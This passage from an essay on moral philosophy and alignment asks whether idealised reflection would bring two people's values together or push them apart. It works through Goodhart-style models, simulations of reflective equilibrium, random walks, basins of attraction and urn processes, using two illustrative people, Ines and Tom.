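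The theorem shows that such values exist, but not that they are close to the designers' own or, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, that they are likely. We can apply the model to Ines and Tom to see how much value each would lose from a given difference. Suppose they share one unit of resources and can turn it into beauty or knowledge, one for one. Ines values beauty twice as much as knowledge, and Tom the reverse. Ines would make only beauty and Tom only knowledge, so each would get 50% of the best possible value from the other's choice. If mixtures are more productive, so that the possible combinations form a quarter circle instead of a straight line, both would choose a mixture and each would get 80% from the other's.

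In the straight-line case, suppose Ines values beauty only 1% more than knowledge, and Tom the reverse. Ines still chooses all beauty and Tom all knowledge. The two futures have nothing in common, but each person would find the other's future about 99% as good as their own. The difference between the futures people choose therefore doesn't show how much each would lose by getting the other's.

### Two tests with numbers

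Suppose Ines and Tom each score a million possible futures in standard deviations above the average future. Their scores have a correlation of 0.9 and are *jointly normal*, which means that each person's scores follow a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Each person's favorite future will score about 4.9 on their own scale. Ines's favorite will score, on average, 0.9 times as much on Tom's scale, or about 4.4. So Tom gets, on average, 90% of his best possible result from Ines's favorite. The percentage is the same for a hundred futures or a trillion.

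This is much milder than the outcome extremal Goodhart suggests, in which Ines's favorite future would be worth no more to Tom than a random one. Alexander noticed the problem himself. The person with the strongest grip still has very strong arms, whereas a believer finds the drugged rats abominable. For his argument to work, the relationship between two people's values has to change outside familiar cases, as it does when the train lines separate. A correlation of 0.9 measured on everyday questions can't rule out such a change.

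The assumption of bell curves matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure equal to the true goal plus a discrepancy, and proved that the effect of pushing the measure higher depends on how often the goal and the discrepancy take extreme values. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring options falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the correlation turns negative, and pushing the measure higher makes things worse. If extreme values of the goal are sufficiently more common, the measure remains an excellent guide however high it is pushed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops their assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and works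 through a case in which extreme discrepancies still do harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user, and used a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was to choose among 100,000 versions of it. Across those versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version that scored highest on the measure got 986, less than 2% of that. So even when the correlation is only slightly lower than Ines and Tom's, almost all of the achievable value can be lost.

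For Ines and Tom, the discrepancy is whatever one of them values and the other doesn't. They will stay close if the most extraordinary futures are extraordinary for reasons they share, but not if each has a private idea of what is extraordinary. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suspect that the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, and cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is some evidence that extremes are common, but not evidence about whether two people would pick the same extremes, because the respondents were comparing their own experiences.

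The other test uses narrow targets. Suppose each person has one ideal future, and the value of any other future falls away from it in a bell shape. If *d* is the distance between Ines's ideal and Tom's, measured in widths (standard deviations) of the bell, then the share of the maximum value that each gets from the other's ideal is

$$e^{-d^2/2}$$

At one width apart, each keeps 61%. At two widths it is 14%, and at three it is about 1%.

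Small differences can add up to a large distance. Suppose a future has a hundred independent features, such as the many free parameters in ethics, and the two ideals are only 0.3 widths apart on each. Any one of these differences alone would reduce the future's value by about 4%. Together they put the ideals three widths apart and leave 1% of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill get a similar effect by treating value as a product of factors. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, because a single low factor makes the whole product low.

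Ines and Tom's values are equally far apart whether their targets are wide or narrow. They lose 10% in one test and up to 99% in the other because of the shape of their values. Nobody has measured that shape for anyone's values over futures like these.

### Wider choices, unchanged values

The gap ratio R can be 1 for both judgments and principles and still be enormous for futures. The gap in chosen futures grows because there are more futures to choose from, so its growth isn't evidence that reflection amplifies differences in values. An AI could widen the gap in an afternoon by offering Ines and Tom many more options.

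How much power they have matters for the same reason. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent with limited enough capabilities can improve on the status quo by pursuing even a crude stand-in for someone's goals, while a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same stand-in would cause a catastrophe. If Tom had the power of a mayor, Ines would probably be pleased with most of what he did.

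Reflection adds to the divergence by pushing people to turn mixed intuitions into a single principle. Alexander writes that his moral intuitions follow all the train lines at once, so he is repelled by any destination that suits one line and abandons another. Before reflection, Ines and Tom may feel the same way, and both would veto the rats and the hymns. If Ines then decides that only pleasure matters, she no longer objects to the rats, and she and Tom no longer share that veto.

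Reflection could even bring two people's values closer while making each person's ideal future less acceptable to the other. Suppose their ideals start one width apart. Over ten thousand years the distance between the ideals halves, but both people become so much more particular that their targets shrink to a sixth of the original width. The ideals are now three of these smaller widths apart. By the usual measure the two people have converged, with an R of 0.5, but the share of value each gets from the other's ideal has fallen from 61% to 1%.

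### Diminishing returns

One reply is that most people don't want unlimited amounts of anything. If Tom's values level off, he might get 99% of what he wants from a single galaxy, and there are about 20 billion within reach. Ines could give him one and hardly notice. The curves that levelled off at 1.50 and 1.53 stayed close together for the same reason.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will settle much. As people get richer, they satisfy the wants that level off quickly and spend the rest on those that don't, such as helping strangers or owning more galaxies than a rival. Wealth doesn't reliably make people altruistic either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year. *No Easy Eutopia* adds that even a person who thinks total value has an upper limit may behave as though it didn't. If the limit applies to the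 whole universe, humanity can affect such a small part of the total that value rises almost in a straight line over that part.

This argument is convincing about how people would spend their resources, but less so about how much they would mind losing them. Suppose Tom gets 99% of his value from the first galaxy and 1% from all the others combined. He would spend nearly all his resources on that last 1%, and he would ask for every galaxy if asking had no downside. But if Ines took all but one galaxy, he would lose only 1% of that value.

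### Compromise

Ines and Tom could also compromise. In the test with jointly normal values, they could pick the future with the highest average of their two scores. Each would then get about 97% of their best, compared with 90% from the other's ideal. With narrow targets, they could choose the midpoint between their ideals, or divide the resources equally and each build their own. The table shows each person's share of the maximum value, assuming that half the resources produce half the value.

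| Distance between ideals | The other person's ideal | Midpoint | Divided resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 width | 61% | 88% | 80% |
| 2 widths | 14% | 61% | 57% |
| 3 widths | 1% | 32% | 51% |

Compromise works well for two people whose values are fairly similar. Once their values differ enough, though, a compromise gives both of them something neither much wants, and they do better to divide what they have and go separate ways, since that always leaves each with at least half.

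Trade can work even better when people want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, so both would get nearly everything they wanted. People can sometimes share the same resources. If Ines cares only about bliss and Tom cares mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise.

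People with very similar values may have less to trade. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods compete for the same resources, and no act of worship will satisfy both. Either could make a better deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "narcissism of small differences". Ines and Tom began with almost everything in common, but if each wants as much as possible of one very specific thing, a deal might get them little more than dividing the resources would.

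One of Alexander's readers suggested a more cautious rule, which could work for several people or for one person with conflicting principles. It would scale the rival sets of values so that they roughly agree about ordinary cases, then choose the future whose lowest score from any set is highest. The rule would reject both the rats and the hymns, and nobody should end up worse off than in an ordinary world.

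All of these arrangements depend on each side having something to bargain with. Carlsmith observes that people already live together without sharing the same values, partly because checks and balances mean they don't have to find out what any one of them would do with unlimited power. Bargaining power also makes threats possible. If Tom can't bear cruelty to animals and Ines doesn't care about it, she could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over his share. Tom would then be worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he gave in.

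## Simulations of people balancing principles against cases

So far we have had to decide for ourselves what Ines and Tom do whenever a principle clashes with an intuition. A few philosophers have written programs in which simulated people settle such clashes by a fixed procedure. The programs are very crude, but they can run thousands of pairs through the whole process of reflection, so we can compare how far apart the two people in a pair are before and after it.

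### Scoring a moral position

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built the model that Freivogel later used. A topic is a fixed list of sentences, together with the arguments that connect them. A simulated person has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a set of principles that ideally implies all of them. She can accept a sentence, reject it or have no view. Every combination of commitments *C* and theory *T* gets a score:

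$$Z = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C \mid C_0)$$

*A* is how well the theory fits the commitments, *S* is how systematic the theory is, and *F* is how faithful the person has been to her initial commitments, *C*₀. The three weights add up to 1. Each of *A*, *S* and *F* equals 1 minus the square of a shortfall, so a small shortfall lowers the value only slightly and a large one lowers it a lot.

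- For fit, count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no view. Divide by the number of sentences in the topic.
- For systematicity, take the number of principles beyond the first and divide by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- For faithfulness, count the initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, and divide by the number of sentences in the topic.

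The person first picks the theory that gives the highest score with her initial commitments. She then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score with it. She repeats these two steps until nothing changes, breaking ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues proved that her score never falls and that the process always stops.

We can score the earlier trolley example by hand, using the three verdicts that Ines and Tom share and the principle against killing one person to save five. Suppose Ines weights fit at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. If she takes the principle as her whole theory, it contradicts her verdict about diverting the trolley, which counts 1, and she hasn't yet accepted the principle as a commitment, which counts 0.3. Her shortfall in fit is 1.3 divided by 4, or 0.325, so her fit is about 0.894. She scores 1 on the other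 two measures, for a total of 0.942. If she used her three verdicts as her theory instead, her fit would be 0.994 but her systematicity only 0.75, for a total of 0.909. She therefore adopts the principle. She then accepts it as a commitment and reverses her verdict about the trolley, which raises her total to 0.994, and she stops there.

Suppose Tom weighs fit at 0.46, systematicity at 0.10 and faithfulness at 0.44. For him, the list of three verdicts scores 0.972 and the principle 0.951, so he keeps the verdicts, rejects the principle and stops at a position that scores 0.975. Ines's endpoint would score 0.9725 by his weights. They started with identical views and now contradict each other on two sentences out of four, only because Ines gives more weight to systematicity and Tom to faithfulness.

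Freivogel tested both of these sets of weights, but he always gave the two members of a pair the same set. His simulations therefore cover people who start from different judgments but reflect in the same way. They leave out differences in temperament, which seemed most likely to compound.

Even with identical weights, a small difference in judgments can grow. An example from Beisbart and colleagues has five verdicts, *a* to *e*, and two rival principles. Principle P implies *a*, *b* and *c* and rules out *d*. Principle Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* and rules out *b*. Someone who starts by accepting all five verdicts has two equally good endpoints, one for each principle, and a random choice in her first step decides between them. If she starts by rejecting *d*, the tie disappears and she ends up with P. By symmetry, someone who starts by rejecting *b* ends up with Q.

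Suppose Ines rejects *d* and Tom rejects *b*. At the start they contradict each other on those two verdicts and agree on the other three. At the end they contradict each other on *b*, *d* and both principles, and each has dropped a verdict that the other still holds. Freivogel's measure of distance counts a contradiction as 2 and a sentence on which only one person has a view as 1, so the gap grows from 4 to 10, an R of 2.5. Two copies of Ines would end with the same views, so this is amplification rather than luck, though most of the growth comes from the two principles, on which neither had a view at first.

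### Thousands of random pairs

To find out how common such cases are, Freivogel generated 13,000 random topics. Each had seven sentences, represented by letters with no moral content, and five to eight random arguments. He gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments and ran the model from each set. He was mainly interested in *full equilibria*, in which no other combination of commitments and theory scores higher and the theory implies exactly what the person accepts. About half of the 26,000 starts reached at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those reached only one.

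In 2,444 pairs, each person's start led to exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 of these pairs, or 27%, both people reached the same one. Freivogel considers this share respectable for random starts, but expects it to fall when more than two people have to agree. In the other 73%, the two people reached different equilibria. Since each start led to only one equilibrium, the different starts must be the cause, but the two people may still have ended closer together than they began.

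Freivogel therefore also counted how many pairs were *compatible*, meaning that someone could accept everything both people accept without contradiction. When a starting position led to several full equilibria, he compared each of them with each of the other person's, which gave 7,368 pairs. Only 7% were compatible before reflection, and 31% were afterward. Among the pairs that began compatible, 17% (about 90) became incompatible, and among those that began incompatible, 27% (about 1,800) became compatible.

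The compatible pairs that split did so roughly as the argument for amplification predicts. Only a clumsy theory could cover both people's commitments, and each person preferred a neater one that suited their own. The two neater theories contradicted each other, and each person then changed their verdicts to fit their own theory.

Reconciliation was so much more common than divergence partly because nearly all the pairs began incompatible. If 90% had begun compatible and the same rates had applied, only about 77% would have been compatible afterward. The share would have stayed the same if about 61% had begun compatible. The argument for amplification is about a population that agrees about more to begin with, and the rates might well be different there. The rise from 7% to 31% also exaggerates how many disagreements people resolved with each other. Freivogel allowed people to begin with commitments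 that contradicted one another, and such a person is automatically incompatible with everybody. Nobody in a full equilibrium contradicts herself, so some of the rise came from people removing contradictions from their own views.

His measure of distance avoids the first of these problems because it varies by degree. We can divide it by its maximum to get a gap between 0 and 1, and calculate R from the average gaps before and after. The table shows the results for all five sets of weights that Freivogel reports.

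| Weights on fit, systematicity, faithfulness | Same endpoint | Compatible before → after | Average gap before → after | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 0.41 → 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 0.54 → 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 0.47 → 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 0.44 → 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.98 |

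On average, people converged only slightly. In the last two rows, where faithfulness has the most weight, the gap between them hardly changed. That is close to what critics such as Singer expected when they called the method too conservative.

Freivogel attributes the convergence to systematicity. Few theories are both short and far-reaching, so people who insist on a neat theory have few options and are more likely to choose the same one. In the last section, the wish for a single neat principle led Ines and Tom to very different views. Both effects are possible because a preference for neatness leaves people fewer views to settle on, but those views may still differ greatly.

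The averages also come from pairs who began very far apart. Freivogel found that agreement rose slightly more for these pairs than for pairs who began close together. With only seven sentences, a single contradiction produces a gap of one in seven, so no pair in his simulations resembles Ines and Tom, who disagree on four questions in a hundred.

In a second set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 random topics and tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments in each. In the median topic, 870 of these sets reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria, so an average of about 40 starting points led to each one. This answers critics who suspected that there would be as many endpoints as starting points. However, in all 30 topics, people accepted every sentence at some endpoint and rejected it at another.

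### Cases that arrive one at a time

Agreement was much harder to reach in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model. Each case is a list of five yes-or-no features, such as YYNYN, so there are 32 possible cases. A person's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance. She accepts every case within that tolerance of the central one and rejects the rest.

She meets the cases one at a time. In some she has an intuition about whether to accept or reject the case, and in the rest she follows her rule. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, she has the same four options as Tweedledum and Tweedledee: she can override the intuition, postpone the case, move the center of her rule or change its tolerance. Some people choose among these at random, and the others each have a favorite that they use at least 90% of the time. Her verdicts are binding, so she can later change her rule only in ways that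 are consistent with all of them.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter illustrate one step using cases with four features. Suppose someone's rule has the center YYYN and a tolerance of 0.25, so she accepts any case that differs from YYYN in at most one feature. She meets NYYY, which differs in two, but she has a strong intuition that she should accept it. If she wants to accept NYYY while changing the center as little as possible, she can move the center to NYYN or YYYY.

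| Center | Cases the rule accepts |
|---|---|
| NYYN | NYYN, YYYN, NNYN, NYNN, NYYY |
| YYYY | YYYY, NYYY, YNYY, YYNY, YYYN |

If two people begin with the same rule but choose differently here, the only cases they both accept are YYYN and NYYY. They now disagree about six of the sixteen possible cases because of a single choice that the method leaves open. They can avoid this if they agree on which features matter most. If both think the first feature matters more than the last, both will change the last one and move to YYYY.

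In the simulations, Baumgaertner and Lassiter put ten people through this process and counted how many different equilibria they reached. When people began with different rules, the average was close to ten. There are 128 equilibria of the ordinary kind, and ten people who each picked one at random would pick about 9.7 different ones, so the process did very little to bring them together. The count ignores how far apart the equilibria are, so it doesn't show that people ended up further apart than they began.

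When all ten began with the same rule, they still diverged, and more so when they had intuitions about more of the cases. Even shared intuitions can lead people to diverge, because each one can conflict with the rule, and each conflict gives two people another chance to choose differently. Intuitions that all pointed toward one key feature did reduce divergence, but only when people had intuitions about no more than a tenth of the cases.

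People who preferred to change their tolerance ended up with fewer equilibria than people who preferred to move their center, because they had fewer options. Some of them became so strict that they no longer accepted any cases. The groups that agreed most shared a starting rule, a favorite way to handle conflicts, a ranking of the features, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about, and the order in which they met the cases. Even then, agreement wasn't guaranteed, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would have so much in common.

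They also checked whether people's rules were close even when they weren't identical. They counted two rules as substantially overlapping if the tolerances were the same and the centers differed in no more than two of the five features. More often than not, the rules didn't overlap even by this standard. But groups that began with the same rule had no initial difference to amplify, so their divergence is evidence only of path dependence.

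### Binding and revisable verdicts

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted people as agreeing only if they reached the same equilibrium, and by that standard 73% of Freivogel's pairs also failed to agree. Most of Freivogel's pairs began far apart, so they had room to move closer, whereas ten people who start with the same rule can only stay together or move apart.

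The rest comes from how the simulated people reflect. In the model from Beisbart and colleagues, a person compares every possible theory at one step and every possible set of commitments at the next, and she can take back any verdict. In the other model, she sees one case at a time and can't take anything back.

This can lead two people who start out agreeing to disagree. Suppose Ines and Tom both start with the center YYYN and a tolerance of 0.25, so both would accept YYYY and NYYN. Neither has an intuition about those two cases. Ines happens to meet YYYY first, and Tom meets NYYN first. Each accepts the case, which makes the verdict binding. Then they both meet NYYY and feel that they should accept it. Ines can't move her center to NYYN, because that would exclude YYYY, so she moves it to YYYY. Tom can't move his to YYYY, because that would exclude NYYN, so he moves it to NYYN. Ines now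 rejects NYYN when she meets it, and Tom rejects YYYY, although both would have accepted either case at the start.

If they had considered the three cases together, they would have found that only one center, NYYY, accepts all of them at that tolerance. They missed this rule, which suited them both, because they met the cases in different orders and couldn't go back. Binding verdicts can also keep people from diverging. If they had each met YYYY first, both would have had to move there.

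Baumgaertner and Lassiter made verdicts binding to guarantee that every individual would reach an equilibrium, but they acknowledge that this may make it harder for individuals to reach the same one. They also warn against comparing the two models directly, since the models represent different ideas of what reflection is.

Revisable verdicts seem to be the better model for extrapolated values, because someone with ten thousand years to think can reopen a case she decided in year three. Binding verdicts better describe a court that follows precedent, or perhaps a philosopher committed to a position she has published. *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) also leans toward revisable verdicts. It defines the equilibrium in terms of probabilities and argues that this explains why philosophers judge theories as wholes rather than piece by piece.

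But nobody could search a whole morality the way the simulated people search seven sentences. Seven sentences allow 2,187 combinations of accepting, rejecting and having no view. A hundred sentences allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and Freivogel notes that a detailed application of the method to one real principle easily involves more than a hundred elements. However patient Ines was, she would have to work through her views in pieces, so the order could affect where she ended up even though none of her verdicts were binding.

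A step-by-step search can get stuck even in the trolley example. Suppose Tom weighs fit at 0.70, systematicity at 0.20 and faithfulness at 0.10. He will again keep his three verdicts and stop at a score of 0.95. Ines's endpoint would score 0.994 by his weights, but he can't reach it by changing only his theory or only his commitments. Freivogel left endpoints like Tom's out of his comparisons, on the grounds that a person who could still do better by her own standards isn't yet justified. That is a fair way to judge the method at its best, but it is less informative about people who stop at the first position they can't see how to improve.

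### More sentences, and other people

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants over a much wider range of settings. They found that the behavior of all four depends crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights, and they declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the variants perform. They measured consistency and how often people reach the best available position, not the gap between two people. Still, given this sensitivity to details, an R of 0.80 for seven sentences may not hold for seven hundred.

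The simulated people in both models also reflect alone, unlike the people in Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who told each other their rules and verdicts would agree much sooner. Their example is a teacher who presents a thought experiment and nudges students toward the same verdict by mentioning which answer most philosophers accept. Freivogel leaves open whether contact would produce consensus or polarization.

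*Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents* (Kopecky, 2022) simulated debates with the same kind of sentences and arguments that Beisbart and colleagues use. Exchanging arguments could polarize the debaters even when they had no social influence on one another, and how much it polarized them depended partly on how they chose their arguments. So talking brings agents closer together if they pass on verdicts, as the teacher does, but it may not if they pass on only reasons.

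Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, object that all such simulations use highly simplistic sets of beliefs, and that the simulated people usually don't learn anything. They propose instead using a language model that answers a list of questions, then repeatedly resamples its answer to one of them given its current answers to all the others. The questions can be in ordinary English, and any answer can be revised. Qiu and colleagues want to explain why this kind of procedure can make a model's answers more accurate, but one could also start it from two slightly different sets of moral answers and measure R.

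## Mathematical models of sensitivity to starting points

Simple mathematical models leave out nearly all the details that the simulations depend on, which makes it easier to see what properties reflection would need for a small difference in values to grow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people's moral reflection so far to a ten-metre walk. In Forethought's essay on convergence, they add that if two people keep walking for a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. A caption in the same essay describes reflection as at least partly a *random walk*, in which each step goes in a random direction. The two models have different implications for Ines and Tom.

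### How fast a gap can grow

Suppose Ines and Tom start at the same point and walk in straight lines whose directions differ by one degree. They are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 2.8 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. The gap is proportional to the distance they walk.

Suppose instead that each of them picks a new direction at random every ten metres. After a hundred miles, the typical gap is about 1.8 kilometres. It grows with the square root of the distance, so they have to walk four times as far to double it. Two copies of Ines would also end up about 1.8 kilometres apart, because every direction is random.

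In a *chaotic* system, a small gap grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every period. If reflection doubled the gap every 500 years, a difference of one part in a million would become a complete disagreement after 20 doublings, or ten thousand years. Making Ines and Tom twice as similar at the start would delay this by only 500 years.

The gap between people's values grows in proportion to time only if a lasting difference in how they reflect keeps pushing them in different directions. Tom's discomfort with vagueness is one such difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another, predicting that people may rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. If Ines and Tom consulted slightly different advisers every day for ten thousand years, their values would keep moving in slightly different directions. A random walk, by contrast, requires only many small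 accidents that nothing later undoes.

Chaos requires differences to keep multiplying. When Ines's principle settled twenty other questions, one difference became many, but only once. For exponential growth, those new differences would have to produce more differences, and so on for thousands of years.

The models so far include nothing that pulls Ines and Tom back together. Suppose that something they share, such as a horror of cruelty, moves each of them 1% of the way back toward a common view every year. In the random walk, the typical gap then levels off at about ten times the size of one year's random step. Without the pull, it would be 141 times that size after ten thousand years. If they drift apart steadily, the gap levels off at about a hundred years' worth of drift. The pull is also much stronger than a chaotic process that doubles the gap every 500 years. But it takes 69 years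 to halve a gap, so a short experiment would probably not detect it.

### Basins of attraction

Things change if there are two places to be pulled toward. Let *x* be how much someone trusts principles over intuitions, where 1 means she always sides with the principle, −1 means she always sides with the intuition, and 0 means she is torn. Suppose her view changes over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3$$

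The left side is the speed at which she moves. At 0.5 the speed is 0.375, so she moves toward 1, and at −0.5 it is −0.375, so she moves toward −1. She stops moving when she reaches either end. She also stays still at exactly 0, but any nudge would send her toward one end or the other. The two basins of attraction are therefore everything above 0 and everything below it.

| Ines starts at | Tom starts at | Gap before | Gap after | R |
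|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.11 |

The same rule amplifies the difference a hundredfold for one pair that starts on opposite sides of the border and removes it entirely for another pair that starts on the same side.

R also depends on when the gap is measured. If Ines starts at 0.3 and Tom at 0.1, both will end at 1, but Ines moves faster at first, so the gap between them widens from 0.20 to about 0.41 before it closes. A researcher who stopped at the widest point would report an R of about 2, even though Ines and Tom would eventually agree completely.

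Now suppose a population starts out spread evenly from −1 to 1. Two people picked at random are 2/3 apart on average. After reflection, half of all pairs are at the same end, with no gap, and the other half are at opposite ends, with a gap of 2, so the average gap is 1. Reflection has increased the average gap by half even though half of all pairs now agree exactly, and reporting only one of these facts would be misleading.

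Among pairs of people who start 0.02 apart, about one in a hundred straddles the border and ends up 2 apart. The other 99 end up in agreement. The average gap after reflection is still about 0.02, because convergence among most pairs cancels out the hundredfold growth in the few that straddle the border.

Similar people would separate often only if there were many borders. Suppose the scale from −1 to 1 were divided into a hundred strips that led alternately to 1 and −1. Pairs that start 0.002 apart would then straddle a border about 10% of the time, and their average gap would grow about a hundredfold. In the simulations with seven sentences, about 40 starting points led to each equilibrium, but we can't tell from that whether they were neighbors or were scattered among starting points that led elsewhere.

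Luck is also a problem near a border. Suppose Ines and Tom start at 0.01 and −0.01, but each first gets a random nudge with a standard deviation of 0.05, perhaps from a bad night's sleep. Ines and Tom end up 1.03 apart on average, but two copies of Ines, nudged independently, end up 0.97 apart, so almost all of the growth comes from the nudges.

### Regular and chaotic reflection

Some writers on LessWrong distinguish *regular* from *chaotic* reflection. In regular reflection, people reach the same endpoint by any route, just as a scientist can reach the same estimate whatever order the data arrive in. In chaotic reflection, a person has many rules, including rules for revising rules. She finds some of them unsatisfactory and tries to generalize them into something coherent, but the result depends on which rule she applies first. This use of "chaotic" is looser than the mathematical one,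 because the order can matter even if small initial differences don't grow exponentially.

On this view, even someone whose reflection eventually becomes regular has to begin with the chaotic kind. The equation is somewhat similar, in that small changes determine where a person ends up when she is near 0 but make no difference when she is deep inside a basin. If moral reflection works the same way, a person who has thought for nine thousand years and no longer finds any argument that moves her has learned that she is far from a border between basins, but not that she would have ended up in the same place by another route.

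*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains why people's reflection might end at bad values. Reflection ends when a person no longer has any urge to revise her values, regardless of what her original values were. If an error leaves her with values she has no urge to revise, she will keep them. The post's example is someone who tries to balance preserving cultures against individual freedom. This is difficult, but it becomes much easier if she drops one of the two, and she is unlikely to take it up again.

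Suppose two copies of Ines start with the same ten values, and each year each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of permanently dropping any given value. After ten thousand years, each has about 3.7 values left, and on average there are about 4.6 values that one copy holds and the other doesn't. After fifty thousand years, that difference falls to about 0.13 because both copies have lost nearly all their values, but someone who measured only the difference would see this as strong convergence.

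One reader of the post suggested a rule that nobody may resolve an inconsistency in a way that simplifies their morality. This rule would have protected the ten values. But another reader pointed out that replacing separate moral rules for different races with one set for everybody also simplifies a morality, and nobody should want to prevent that.

A third reader doubted that there has to be a resting point. Someone might make a long series of changes, each of which seems an improvement, and then find that she prefers the state she started in. She could repeat this cycle forever. The equation above can't represent her, because a person whose speed depends only on her position on a single line can never return to a position she has left. With two or more dimensions she could, and the gap between her and someone else on the same circuit might alternately grow and shrink indefinitely.

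### Choices that reinforce themselves

The equation doesn't account for past choices, but siding with a principle once may make it easier to side with it again. The standard model of this is *Pólya's urn*, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and keeps doing this forever. If red stands for siding with the principle and blue for siding with the intuition, Ines is equally likely to do either in her first conflict. If she sides with the principle, the chance that she does so next time is 2/3, and after ten in a row it is 11/12.

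*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the classic result that the share of red balls almost certainly settles to a random value, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Two copies of Ines who both start with one ball of each color will therefore end up with shares that differ by 33 percentage points on average. Most of this difference comes from early draws. The color of the first draw changes the expected final share by 33 percentage points, while the color of the 101st changes it by about 1.

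This is path dependence, since the two copies start out identical. To look for amplification, suppose Ines starts with 11 red and 9 blue balls and Tom with 9 red and 11 blue, so their shares of red are ten percentage points apart. In Pólya's urn, the expected final share always equals the starting share. Averaged over many copies, Ines and Tom therefore stay exactly ten points apart, so the urn preserves the initial difference but doesn't amplify it. One copy of Ines and one copy of Tom will end up about 15 points apart on average, but most of that gap is luck, since two copies of Ines will end up about 12 points apart.

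A small change to the rule changes this result. Suppose the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of its number of balls, so that the leading color is drawn more often than its share of the balls. One color eventually takes over. For Ines it is red nearly four times in five, and for Tom it is blue just as often. Two copies of Ines end up at opposite extremes about a third of the time, while Ines and Tom do so about two thirds of the time. This extra disagreement is far larger than the ten points that separated Ines and Tom at the start, so the rule amplifies their initial difference.

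If each draw instead adds two balls of the drawn color and one of the other, the share of red heads toward 50% from any starting point, so Ines and Tom converge. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* attributes the important long-run behavior to whether an urn is Pólya-like or has a systematic drift of this kind, which makes it Friedman-like. The economist Brian Arthur and colleagues used both kinds of urn to model how industries cluster and how companies come to dominate markets.

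It isn't obvious which urn is most like moral reflection. Every time Ines sides with a principle, she may become more attached to it, but she also has to accept another counterintuitive verdict. If her discomfort with these verdicts builds up, it works like the extra ball of the other color. If she gets used to them, the principle that is ahead might win more than its share of later cases, as in the urn with squares.

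### First impressions

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who tend to misread new information as support for what they already believe. Such people become overconfident, and may become nearly certain of something false however much evidence they see.

Suppose a claim is true, and 60% of the evidence supports it. Ines and Tom never misread evidence that fits their current belief, but each unknowingly misreads 30% of the evidence against it as supporting it. As a result, 72% of the evidence seems to support the claim when they believe it, and 58% seems to count against it when they disbelieve it, so either belief can sustain itself.

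Suppose Ines starts 60% confident in the claim and Tom 40%, so that each is one piece of evidence away from being undecided. Ines has about a 9% chance of ending up certain that the claim is false, and Tom has about a 44% chance. If they read the evidence correctly, both would eventually find the truth.

In a dispute about facts, this misreading is a mistake that idealized reflection should presumably remove. In ethics, it's harder to say what counts as misreading. If Ines thinks less of an argument because it conflicts with her considered judgments, she is following the method of reflective equilibrium. Idealization might therefore remove the bias from her factual beliefs but leave something very similar in her values.

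### When people who see the same evidence must agree

The strongest mathematical case for convergence concerns Bayesian learners, who assign a probability to each hypothesis and update it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two such learners see the same endless stream of evidence and agree about what is possible, their predictions will converge.

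QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A skeptic initially puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about 11%, and an optimist puts it at about 89%. After *n* flips, their estimates differ by 7/(*n* + 9), which falls from 0.78 at the start to about 0.011 after 600 flips, for an R of about 0.015.

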